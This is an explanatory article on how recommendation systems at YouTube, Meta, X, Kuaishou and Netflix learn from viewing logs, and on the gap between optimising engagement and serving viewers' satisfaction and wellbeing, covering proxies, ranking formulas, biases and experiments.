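# Recommendation systems trained on viewer data: engagement against satisfaction

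## Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing, and why services came to optimise the first

A recommendation system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see next from a stock far too large for anyone to look through. These systems fill YouTube's home page, the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the rows of films on Netflix and the playlists of music services. On YouTube, they drive more viewing than search or channel subscriptions do, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, an engineer at the company.

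In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by overall popularity and showed everyone much the same page. Current systems learn from viewer data, which records what each person saw and did, including watch time, skips, likes, shares, searches, follows and occasional survey answers. Most of these are implicit signals, which the service infers from behaviour. Explicit signals are given on purpose, such as a star rating or a tap on "not interested". A model trained on this data predicts what the person will do with each candidate item, and the service combines the predictions into a ranking score, usually a weighted sum, that sets the order of the feed. People have long disagreed about which predictions should go into that score.

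### One evening, four measures

People often use four words in that argument interchangeably: engagement, retention, satisfaction and wellbeing. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, gives the usual definitions of engagement and retention. Engagement is any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or a minute of watching. Retention is whether people come back over the following days, weeks or months, which companies track by counting daily or monthly active users. Satisfaction is a person's own judgement of whether the content or the time was worthwhile, usually measured by asking them about a single item or the service as a whole. Wellbeing is how the person's life is going more broadly, including mood, mental health, sleep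 and life satisfaction.

In an invented example of an ordinary evening, a woman opens a video app at 9 pm to find out how to fix a dripping tap, and a four-minute clip shows her. She lets the feed continue through some comedy and a recipe. From about 10 pm, it plays a long series of clips about a quarrel between two celebrities, and she leaves an annoyed comment under one of them. She puts the phone down at 11:40 pm.

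Her engagement is high, at two hours and forty minutes plus a comment, and most of it came from the quarrel. If asked to rate the clips, she would have given the tap video five stars and the quarrel one or two, so she was most satisfied with what she spent the least time on. She slept an hour less than she meant to, which slightly harmed her wellbeing, though even that is arguable if the clips took her mind off a bad day. She opened the app again the next night, so her retention looks fine until she deletes the app in spring. Goodrow admits that he too has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

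The four measures need not conflict. If she had spent the same time on a film she loved, all four might have risen. But the service's watch-time log would look much the same for both evenings, which makes it hard for the service to tell them apart.

### Choices as evidence of what people want

Treating watch time as a sign of value relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want, rather than stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, appealed to revealed preference in February 2026, when he testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube addict and harm minors. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that he called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, and said he assumed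 that people do more of what is valuable to them. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether doing more of something could also reflect addiction. Zuckerberg said that it could, but that he didn't think this applied to Instagram.

Inferring what people want from what they consume can fail even without addiction. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties the bowl of crisps in front of him. His host may conclude that he loves crisps and refill the bowl. The guest may indeed love them, or he may have been hoping the host would move the bowl. If he had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would be a safer bet. A well-meaning host can get this wrong if he knows only what the guest ate, and so can a service run only to make its users happy if it knows only what they consumed. The paper models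 the conflict as one between an impulsive self and a reflective one.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality information, yet often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings firm NewsGuard scores as unreliable. The final sample was 20 people, and the researchers deliberately left out four who showed no such gap, so the study is better evidence of how young adults explain the gap than of how common it is.

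Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence of what people value. People like to look good to whoever is asking, and small differences in wording change their answers. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports from experience that users often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time.

### How a proxy drifts from its goal

A proxy is a measure used in place of something that can't be measured. A reliable proxy can become unreliable once people optimise for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on metrics for online experiments, cites the familiar case of a site that uses clickbait to raise its click rate and gets more clicks but less satisfied readers.

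A proxy *M* can be written as the goal *G* plus a discrepancy *ξ*, so that *M* = *G* + *ξ*. Here *G* might be how much a viewer values a video and *M* how long she watches it. The two may correlate well in an ordinary batch of videos, but a recommender searches an enormous stock for the items with the highest *M*, and a video can reach the top either because it is good or because it holds attention for some other reason. The harder the recommender selects for *M*, the more *ξ* it selects along with *G*. If *G* and *ξ* are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of any gain in *M* is a gain in *G*. If *ξ* has the longer tail, so that extreme watch times come mostly from it, *G* can level off while *M* keeps rising.

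*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sorts such cases by what happens to the expected value of *G* as *M* approaches its maximum. If there is no Goodhart effect, the expected value of *G* rises to its maximum. In the weak case it stays below that maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

How far engagement differs from what viewers value also depends on the content. Cunningham compares optimising for engagement to selling apples by looks alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful, bland apples. This matters little for jokes and pictures, which viewers can judge on the spot, but much more for news stories and health claims, whose worth depends on whether they are true.

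### Why services settled on engagement

Better measures than watch time are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a one-question survey on about 0.5% of video views, and that viewers click on under 2% of those surveys. Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore yields an answer, while every view yields a watch time within seconds and at almost no cost. Kuaishou shows so few surveys because they interrupt viewers.

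Retention has a different drawback. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes return visits as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. If the woman with the dripping tap comes back on Thursday, nobody can tell which of Tuesday's clips brought her back. The log also contains nothing that anyone could label as her sleep.

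Cunningham argues that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up much engagement to get it. Teams still receive short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. Predicting clicks is also a well-defined engineering problem with a record of success, whereas judging quality is open-ended, and many engineers consider it paternalistic.

Services also had a financial reason to optimise engagement. More time on a service means more room for advertisements, and YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) told video makers that more watching meant more revenue for them. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26% on the year before (Meta, 2026). Advertising cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Netflix, which built its business on subscriptions,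 also relies on engagement. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) measures the value of Netflix's recommendations by how much viewing they add, partly because engagement is correlated with retention.

Company heads reply that unhappy users are bad for business. At the same Los Angeles trial, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said that decisions that make money but harm people's wellbeing do not benefit the company in the long run (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). This is plausible, but the incentive protects viewers only if the company can detect their unhappiness before they leave, and the measures that would detect it are scarce.

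Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can optimise a metric: as a headline goal for the whole firm, as a team's target over six to twelve months, as the test for launching a feature, and as a term in the ranking score. Zuckerberg testified that he had stopped giving teams goals for time spent. Lanier showed the jury internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. A company can drop time spent as a team target but still track it for the whole firm or rank by predicted watch time, so evidence about one level is weak evidence about the others.

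### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube had by then replaced one proxy with another. When Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011, the system was maximising clicks. He later described the result in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a thumbnail of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the punch, then back out and try another video. The system counted each of these clicks as a view, and therefore as a success. Uploaders learned to exploit this, including the "Reply Girls", whom Goodrow discussed in an interview with WNYC Studios.

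In March 2012 YouTube announced that time watched would become the leading signal for suggested videos. Its *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) likened ranking by clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had flicked past it. The change took effect on 15 March, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow told Business Insider that he swung between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before, and watching for longer. That October YouTube extended the change to search.

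Watch time was surely the better proxy, since a viewer who abandons a video after five seconds has shown fairly clearly that she didn't like it. But the company also took more watching as a sign that viewers were "happier with the content they've found". In the radio interview, Goodrow compared watch time to customers telling a camera shop how much they liked a camera after buying it. That comparison fits a survey better, because watch time is closer to a record of how often the customers picked up the camera.

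Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube's executives had begun to talk about rewarding videos according to a rubric for responsibility, though the company did not say whether it had abandoned watch time. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that not all watch time is equal, and YouTube now uses satisfaction surveys as well. YouTube's current help page, *Recommendations*, gives the aim as "relevant and satisfying viewing experiences".

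### Reading the experiments

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from A/B tests, in which the service randomly assigns users to a control group that keeps the existing version or a treatment group that gets the change. Analysts then compare the two groups' averages. Because assignment is random, any difference too large to be chance must come from the change.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a typical result from Pinterest, where people collect and save images. The experiment changed the recommendations in one part of the app by using a model that accounted for whether people return to what they save. The treatment group spent 0.39% more time in the app overall, and the number of active users rose by 0.1%. For a person who spends 40 minutes a day in an app, 0.39% is about nine seconds. No individual would notice the difference, but it adds up over a whole user base, and the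 paper presents the gains as notable.

The tests companies use to decide whether to launch a change usually run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, which is too short to detect people slowly tiring of a service. To measure longer-term effects, companies keep a "holdout" group on the old version for months. Averages can also mislead, because an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

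Researchers often judge ranking as a whole by comparing it with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. Cunningham and colleagues give three cautions about the platforms' own experiments of this kind. First, the ranked feed depends on many things besides predicted engagement, including quality filters, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. Second, the "chronological" feed usually keeps some filters and diversity rules too. Third, the experiments measure only the viewers whose feeds changed, so they miss how people might post differently if every feed were chronological.

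Researchers report effects on time and clicks as percentages. Mood and life satisfaction are measured on different questionnaire scales, so researchers convert those effects into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If life satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 10 has an SD of 2, an effect of 0.1 SD is a fifth of a point. On a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. An effect of 0.5 SD would move the same person to about the 69th. For this subject, 0.1 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a large one.

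Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting even an effect of that size at the usual significance threshold, an experiment needs roughly 6,300 people in each group. A modest study that finds "no significant effect" on wellbeing may therefore have been too small to detect one.

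### Two versions of the complaint

The strong complaint against engagement ranking is that it makes people worse off than they would be with a simpler feed or without the service: less happy, more anxious or shorter of sleep. The Los Angeles plaintiff went further, claiming that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression. The weaker complaint is that engagement ranking serves people less well than it could. Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked at the platforms, take roughly this view when they write of "much unrealized potential" in signals other than engagement.

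Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, or with a month off the app, can test the strong form, though a month off also removes friends' messages and everything else in the app. Neither comparison is much use for testing the weak form, because a ranked feed can easily beat newest-first order and still fall well short of the best ranking available. To test the weak form, researchers need a rival ranking built on some other target and a measure of what the viewer gave up. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret this way, as the user's loss from following a recommendation, whereas most research on recommenders counts the platform's loss from making a poor one.

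## How viewing records become a ranked feed

The woman with the dripping tap puts her phone down at 11:40 pm. Before she opens the app the next night, the service turns her evening's viewing into training data. When she returns, it narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates and ranks them while the app loads.

Two papers by YouTube engineers describe this layout in detail: *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) and *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019). Much of the engineering in them is now outdated, but X, Meta and YouTube still build feeds in similar stages.

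### From the log to training labels

The service adds a line to its log for every video it shows her. A few lines from her evening might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Start | Video | Place in feed | Length | Watched | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:02 | Fixing a dripping tap | from search | 240 s | 240 s | none |
| 21:06 | Comedy sketch | 1 | 45 s | 45 s | like |
| 21:07 | Lentil soup recipe | 2 | 90 s | 20 s | none |
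| 22:10 | Celebrity quarrel, part 1 | 41 | 60 s | 60 s | comment |

Real logs contain much more. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) is based on files that 347 TikTok users had downloaded from the company about themselves. The files list every video and the time viewing began; every like, search, comment and share; the accounts each person follows; and the time, device and IP address of each login. Together, the users had received 9.2 million videos. They left 55% of them before the end, mostly before the halfway point, so early exits make up much of the data such a service can learn from.

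To train a model, engineers split each line into what the service knew before she saw the video and what she did afterwards. The first part supplies the features, such as her history, the video's topic and length, the time of day and her device. The second supplies the labels, which the model learns to predict. Zhao and colleagues treat clicks and likes as yes-or-no labels, and viewing time and ratings as numbers. They also classify likes and dismissals as "satisfaction", although a like is an action rather than an answer to a question.

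The training penalty for a numerical label is the squared error. For a yes-or-no label to which the model gave probability *p*, it is −ln *p* if the action happened and −ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't. If the model had given the comedy sketch a 2% chance of a like, her like would have added 3.9 to the penalty, compared with 0.02 if she hadn't clicked like. Training adjusts the model's parameters, about a billion of them at YouTube in 2016, to reduce the total penalty over hundreds of billions of examples.

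Missing feedback in the log doesn't necessarily mean that a viewer disliked a video. The viewer didn't press "like" on the tap video, but perhaps only because she was holding a spanner, and most videos never come with a survey. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for YouTube Shorts that leaves missing feedback out of the penalty instead of counting it as a "no".

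The order of events also matters. Covington and colleagues got better results by predicting each person's next video from the history up to that moment than by hiding a random video from the history and predicting it from what came before and after. People watch serials in order, and often start with the best-known artists in a genre before moving on to smaller ones, so what they watched later can give away the hidden video. That information isn't available when the system makes a real recommendation.

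### Viewers and videos as vectors

The model represents each video as a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. These numbers start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. Videos that appeal to the same people tend to end up with similar vectors.

To build a viewer's vector, Covington and colleagues averaged the vectors of everything she had watched, did the same for her search terms, added details such as her location, and passed the result through several layers of a neural network. Suppose a vector has only two numbers, the first for home repairs and the second for celebrities. One tap video at (1, 0) and three quarrel clips at (0, 1) average to (0.25, 0.75). The model measures how well a new video fits her by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, so a new plumbing video gets 0.25 and a new gossip video gets 0.75, even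 though the tap video was the one she found useful. Real vectors have many more numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance.

In training, a function called softmax turns these products into probabilities:

P(she watches video *i* next) = exp(*u* · *v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u* · *v*ⱼ)

Here *u* is her vector, *v*ᵢ is the vector of video *i*, and the sum runs over all the videos. When she opens the app, the service needs only the videos with the largest products, which it can find with a fast nearest-neighbour search.

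A model trained on past viewing also tends to favour older videos. To correct this, Covington and colleagues gave the model the age of each training example as a feature, then set that age to zero for live recommendations.

### Retrieval

A large model would take too long to score every video on the service, so a faster step called retrieval, or candidate generation, comes first. In 2019, YouTube ran several retrieval methods side by side. One matched the topic of the video playing, another found videos that people often watched along with it, and a third used the viewer's history. YouTube pooled the results and passed a few hundred videos on for ranking. The published code of X (2026), formerly Twitter, similarly combines posts from accounts a person follows with posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere.

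Newer systems can also retrieve videos by working out what they are about. *NEXT* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval method at Meta that uses a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. Ordinary retrieval often misses obvious sequels, so someone who has watched "Part 1" may never see "Part 2". The Meta system looks for such markers in the on-screen text and speech and links the episodes directly. If it finds none, the model writes a search query for what the viewer may want next, such as the outcome of an experiment, and then checks whether the resulting videos really follow on. Meta runs these slow steps in advance, so the live app only has to look up a stored link.

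In a live test, the new route raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%. It might take the woman from the tap video to one about choosing a washer, or from part 1 of the quarrel to part 2. Both are logical continuations, and the method has no specific way of determining which she would be happier to have watched.

Retrieval also limits everything after it, because the ranking model can't promote a video that isn't among the candidates.

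### Predicting each action

The ranking model scores only a few hundred videos, so it can use far more information about each. On a page of thumbnails, the time a viewer will spend on a video depends on whether they click and how long they then watch. Covington and colleagues predicted the two together with weighted logistic regression.

Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click. The weighted version counts each clicked example once for every second watched and each unclicked example once. The odds it learns then equal the total seconds watched divided by the number of showings without a click. If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks of 100 seconds each, the odds are 2,000 / 980, or about 2.04, close to the true average of 2 seconds per showing. The approximation is good only when clicks are rare. The method doesn't carry over directly to full-screen feeds like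 TikTok's, where videos play automatically and there are no unclicked examples.

By 2019 YouTube was using one network to predict many actions. If every prediction shares the same layers, what helps the network predict clicks may make it worse at predicting ratings. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a "mixture of experts", in which several small networks, the experts, process the same input, and each task has its own gate that decides how much to draw on each of them. For task *k* the combined output is

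*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σᵢ *g*ₖᵢ(*x*) *f*ᵢ(*x*)

where *f*ᵢ is expert *i* and the gate's weights *g*ₖᵢ add up to one. In a live test, a network with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45%, and ratings in viewer surveys by 3.07%, over a smaller network with shared layers. Simply enlarging the shared network to the same computing cost raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%, so about three-fifths of the gain in ratings was available from size alone.

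### The ranking score

Written out, the weighted sum that turns these predictions into a ranking score is:

score = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (predicted action *k*)

In an invented example, a service uses the formula score = expected watch seconds + 100 × P(like) + 400 × P(share), where P stands for probability, and has two candidates:

| Video | Expected watch time | P(like) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
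| A | 40 s | 0.02 | 0.005 | 40 + 2 + 2 = 44 |
| B | 22 s | 0.06 | 0.02 | 22 + 6 + 8 = 36 |

The service shows A first, even though the viewer is three times as likely to like B and four times as likely to share it. If the company raised the weight on shares from 400 to 1,000, A would score 47 and B 48, so B would come first. The two tie at a weight of about 933. The predictions about the viewer would stay the same, but the company would value a share at 1,000 seconds of watching instead of 400. It cannot determine from the log which figure is right.

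In 2019, YouTube engineers tuned the weights by hand for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. Their formula multiplied the predictions instead of adding them. Such formulas usually raise each prediction to the power of its weight, so the logarithm of the score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the predictions. With multiplication, a single prediction near zero can greatly lower a video's score even when the other predictions are high.

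YouTube has since moved away from hand tuning. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a system YouTube now uses that learns how to combine the short-term predictions so that the whole list does best over the long term. YouTube also trains a model to predict survey answers for viewers who never gave any. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, the director, Beaupré, describes a system with no fixed weighting and says that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". One short formula therefore can no longer describe YouTube's score, and perhaps never could.

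### Weights that have become public

Facebook's best-known weights date from 2018, when the company reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal published the internal point values in September 2021, from documents copied by the former employee Frances Haugen. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, with further adjustments for how closely the people knew each other. The woman's annoyed comment under the quarrel could have counted as much as thirty likes, because the points depended on the type of action, not on whether she was glad to have seen the clip.

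Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", had a high weight, and that the company had already changed the published file once. Some weights looked bizarre at first sight. A like had a weight of 0.5, while Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives about +75 for a reply that the post's author engages with and about −369 for a report.

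Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of its action, and these probabilities vary widely. Suppose a post has a 7% chance of getting a like from a certain user and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report. The like adds 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035 to the score and the report subtracts 0.0001 × 369 = 0.037, so the two roughly cancel. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect. It is therefore hard to tell what drives a feed from a table of weights without also knowing how often people take each action.

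X released new code in January 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks and called the algorithm "dumb", according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. CodePointer's *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* finds that the score combines 18 predicted probabilities and one further metric. Four of the weights are negative, so a post loses points if the user is likely to respond by blocking someone. A major update followed on 15 May. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the updated code, reports that a like has a weight of 0.5, the same as in 2023. A like may still matter more or less than it did then, because only the size of a weight relative to the others affects the order of posts.

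### Rules for variety and safety

YouTube's 2019 model scored each candidate separately, because comparing candidates with one another would have taken too much computing when serving recommendations. X's model also blocks candidates from influencing each other, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. With separate scoring, ten nearly identical clips about one quarrel can all score highly, so a later step has to spread them out.

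X lowers the score of each further post by the same author, using a multiplier that falls exponentially towards a floor. With a floor of 0.3, and assuming for illustration that the distance to the floor halves with each post, the first post would keep its full score, the second 65% and the third 47.5%. A separate rule lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Safety rules also work against the score. YouTube limits recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Outside evaluators judge a sample of videos, and YouTube trains models on their consensus to identify borderline videos at scale. YouTube says the changes it announced in 2019 cut US watch time on such videos, when recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to, by 70% that year. It aims to keep views from such recommendations below 0.5%. These videos had been getting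 that watch time under the ordinary ranking, so YouTube needed a separate rule to limit them.

### What has changed in newer systems

In 2016 Covington and colleagues wrote that the main difficulty in preparing data for ranking was representing a viewer's actions over time. Their system averaged these actions, which discarded their order, and engineers compensated with hundreds of hand-designed features, such as a viewer's past interactions with a channel.

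X now does this with a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, adapted from xAI's Grok-1 language model. The transformer predicts a user's next response from their sequence of likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer can also weigh the same history differently for each candidate. When it scores a plumbing video for the woman, it can give most of the weight to the one tap video and little to the quarrel clips, which a plain average can't do.

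Generative recommenders such as Kuaishou's OneRec, which Deng, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, combine retrieval and ranking in one model. OneRec gives each video a short code and generates the codes of the next few videos, much as a language model generates words. The developers still have to choose what to optimize for, because a further round of training teaches the model to prefer some lists of videos to others.

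The older layout is still in use. The Shorts model that Chang and colleagues describe replaced a multi-task model inside a pipeline that still ends in a scoring formula. Old and new systems also learn from the same kind of log, and a better network doesn't by itself fix flaws in the data.

### Longer videos collect more watch time

A viewer may well watch 40 seconds of a four-minute video that bores her, twice as long as she can watch a 20-second video she loves, unless she replays it. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) reports that watch time rose with video length across more than 20 billion viewings on Kuaishou, and that the feed had drifted towards longer videos over eleven months.

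Dividing watch time by length overcorrects. People finish short videos more often, so ranking by the share watched favours them, as Chang and colleagues point out. YouTube uses both average time viewed and average percentage viewed.

Zhan and colleagues start from the observation that length affects the data in two ways. It affects how long people watch, which a prediction of watch time ought to reflect. It also affects which videos the system shows, and so which examples dominate the training data. To keep the first effect and remove the second, they estimate watch time separately at each length and combine the estimates according to how common each length is:

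E[*W* | do(*U*, *V*)] = Σ_d P(*D* = *d*) E[*W* | *U*, *V*, *D* = *d*]

*W* is watch time, *U* the viewer, *V* the video and *D* its length. The "do" means that the formula describes what would happen if one set the viewer and video directly, without letting length influence which videos appear. Since any given video has only one length, in practice the method uses the estimate for that video's length group. It has five steps:

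1. Sort the training examples by video length and cut them into equal-sized groups. Thirty groups worked about best.
2. Within each group, work out the distribution of watch times.
3. Replace each watch time with its percentile in its own group. Suppose that 18 seconds is longer than 60% of viewings in a group of 20-second videos, while 40 seconds beats only 30% of viewings in a group of four-minute videos. The labels become 0.6 and 0.3.
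4. Train one model on all the groups together to predict the percentile from the viewer and the video, including its length.
5. For a new video, predict the percentile and convert it back into seconds using the distribution for that video's group.

Using one model for all the groups keeps the system small enough to run. Too many groups make the results worse, because each group then has too few examples to estimate its distribution reliably.

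On 135 million test examples, the method put about 71.5% of pairs of videos in the right order of watch time, compared with 68.4% for a model that predicted seconds directly. Most of that improvement came from using percentiles, because the method already reached 70.8% with a single group, which doesn't correct for length. Grouping had a larger effect on the average error, which fell from 36.5 seconds with one group to about 26.5 with thirty. The direct model's average error was 28.2 seconds.

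Kuaishou then tried the method for 24 hours on 5% of its users, more than 15 million people. Watch time rose by 0.746%, compared with about 0.1% for a typical improvement to the system. Likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change significantly.

This correction makes predictions of watch time more accurate but leaves watch time as the goal. In the example above, the last step converts 0.6 back into 18 seconds and 0.3 back into 40, so a service that ranks by predicted seconds still puts the four-minute video first. People watched more in the live test, but the test did not show that they liked what they saw any better.

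Later methods rank by the corrected measure itself. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, compares each viewing with other people's viewings of the same video and with the same person's viewings of videos of similar length. Each comparison gives a percentile. The method converts both percentiles to positions on a bell curve and combines them. If a viewing is at the 80th percentile on both, the combined figure is about the 88th, because the two pieces of evidence agree.

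Comparing each viewing with other people's viewings of the same video gives every video an average percentile of one half, whether most people love it or abandon it. That label can show who likes a video more than others do, but not whether the video is good, so the method relies on comparison with the viewer's other viewings to detect differences in quality.

On Shorts, Chang and colleagues train one part of their model to predict a viewer's actions from only the video's length, the viewer's habits and the session, and a second part to predict what the first part misses. Using only the second part to score videos raised what they call a "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67% over a 14-day test. The new model was slightly worse than the old one at predicting whether people would finish a video, but much better at predicting likes.

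### Higher places draw more attention

People tend to choose what is near the top of a list. On YouTube, the click rate fell steadily from the first position to the ninth, but this is weak evidence on its own because the system puts the videos it scores highest first.

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, separated the two explanations. They showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, rotating the same ten posts through different positions. Participants picked one to three posts they wanted to read more about. A post's odds of being picked were about 40% lower in positions six to ten than at the top. For example, a post with a 25% chance at the top would have about a 17% chance in the lower positions. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices, and they rated a post's relevance and quality much the same wherever it appeared.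 Because they were choosing from still images and had been told to pick something, the exact figure may not carry over to a live feed, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

A model trained on such clicks will overrate whatever the previous model put at the top. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that receives only the position and device type, and they added its output to the main model's prediction during training. The side network can then account for the clicks that came from a good position, while the main network fits the rest. In live use, the system treats the position as unknown. Adding the side network raised engagement by 0.24%, whereas giving the position to the main network as an ordinary feature lowered it by 0.07%.

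### No data on what nobody saw

A service finds out how people respond only to the videos it shows them. Suppose a retired plumber posts an excellent series on old taps, and retrieval never picks it. The log then contains no views, likes or skips for the series, so the next model is unlikely to pick it either. Zhao and colleagues call this a feedback loop, in which each model inherits the biases of the one that generated its data.

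A standard statistical correction weights each viewing by one divided by the probability that the service would show that video. If the probability was 1%, the viewing counts a hundred times. This helps with rarely shown videos, although the estimates become erratic when a few viewings carry huge weights. It can't help with a video that had no chance of appearing, since the weight would be one divided by zero.

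When a video has no viewing records, a service can guess its appeal from its content or show it to some people and see how they respond. A model that processes titles, images and speech can place the plumber's series near other repair videos before anyone has watched it. A service can also reserve some places in the feed for unfamiliar videos, at the risk of wasting viewers' time on poor ones. Making better use of scarce data also helps. The Shorts model improved new videos' success in attracting early engagement and reaching a wider audience by more than 2%.

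The same gap makes new ranking systems hard to judge without trying them on live viewers. An engineer can test a model against last month's log, but those viewers were responding to the old system's choices, and nobody knows how they would have responded to the videos the new one would choose. Zhao and colleagues often found that results on past data disagreed with those from live viewers, which is one reason companies rely so heavily on A/B tests.

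## How much personalisation raises engagement

Published estimates of how much personalisation raises engagement range from under 1% to about 60%, mostly because the studies compare recommenders with different baselines. A good recommender raises engagement a lot compared with random picks, but very little compared with its own version from a month earlier.

### Random picks and popular titles

Showing random films to millions of paying customers would be an expensive experiment, so Netflix's researchers estimated the outcome from ordinary viewing records. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* uses 35 days of data from early 2025 on about two million US subscribers, who had some 7,000 films and series to choose from. In its model, a subscriber plays one title or nothing on a given day, and the appeal of title *j* to subscriber *i* is

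appeal = *A*ᵢ · *B*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ε*

*A*ᵢ summarises what the subscriber has watched so far, *B*ⱼ describes the title, and *ε* is chance. The bonus *β*ⱼ applies only when Netflix recommends the title, and its size also depends on how prominently the title is placed on the page. Watching nothing has an appeal of zero, again plus chance. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. If only one film were on offer, with an appeal of −2 before chance, the subscriber would play it on 12% of days, and a bonus of 1 would raise that to 27%.

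It is hard to estimate how much a recommendation increases viewing of a title, because Netflix recommends titles mainly to people who were likely to watch them anyway. Simply comparing people who saw the recommendation with people who didn't would overstate its effect. The researchers instead used small random variations that the recommendation system introduces to learn. They then checked their model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix made some kinds of title more prominent and others less. The model's predicted shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

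The researchers then used the model to simulate simpler recommenders. They measured engagement as the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day. Random recommendations would cut it by 16%, and showing everyone the most popular titles would cut it by 12%. Matrix factorisation, a simple form of the personalisation Netflix used about ten years earlier, would cut it by only 4%. So showing popular titles recovers a quarter of the engagement that random recommendations would lose, matrix factorisation recovers another half, and the following decade of work accounts for the last quarter.

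The figure for random picks is the least certain, because the experiment that checked the model changed subscribers' pages about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, and a whole page of random titles would be a far bigger change. The researchers think their estimates are probably too low, since subscribers would come to trust a worse recommender less.

Even so, these losses are much smaller than the commonly cited share of Netflix viewing that comes from recommendations, which *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 80%. Not all of that viewing would vanish without good recommendations, because most people who sit down to watch something will find something, by searching or by settling for a weaker suggestion.

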